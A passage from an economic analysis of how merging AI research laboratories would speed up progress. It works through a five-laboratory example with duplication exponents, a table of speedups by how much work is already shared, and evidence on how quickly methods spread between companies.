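where σ now measures substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times when it can do 90 percent of them. More chips would therefore help a pooled project much more once AI could do nearly all of the research.

### Five equal laboratories

Suppose five laboratories have equal staff and computing power, share nothing, and often repeat one another's work. Merging them would give the combined project five times the research input of each. Its search for better methods would advance 5^λ times as fast as one laboratory's, where λ is the exponent that allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.4 the project would advance 1.9 times as fast, so research that would have taken one laboratory two years would take about 13 months. At λ = 0.7 it would advance 3.1 times as fast, and the same research would take about 8 months.

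The gain shrinks if the laboratories already learn from each other. In the next table, each laboratory can use some fraction of the others' work without repeating it.

| Share of the others' work each laboratory can already use | Speedup at λ = 0.4 | Speedup at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| A quarter | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Half | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Laboratories that share everything and divide the work already act as one project, so merging them adds nothing. The illustration also assumes that the merged project would try as wide a range of ideas as the separate laboratories would.

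Nobody has measured where today's companies belong in this table. They keep many methods secret, but they also hire one another's researchers and read the same published papers. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable model in October 2026 was only six to seven months behind the leading private models at cybersecurity tasks, which suggests that knowledge spreads quickly. However, the model's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, may have found the necessary methods itself rather than learned them from others. If most important methods do reach rivals within about half a year, the true speedup is probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.
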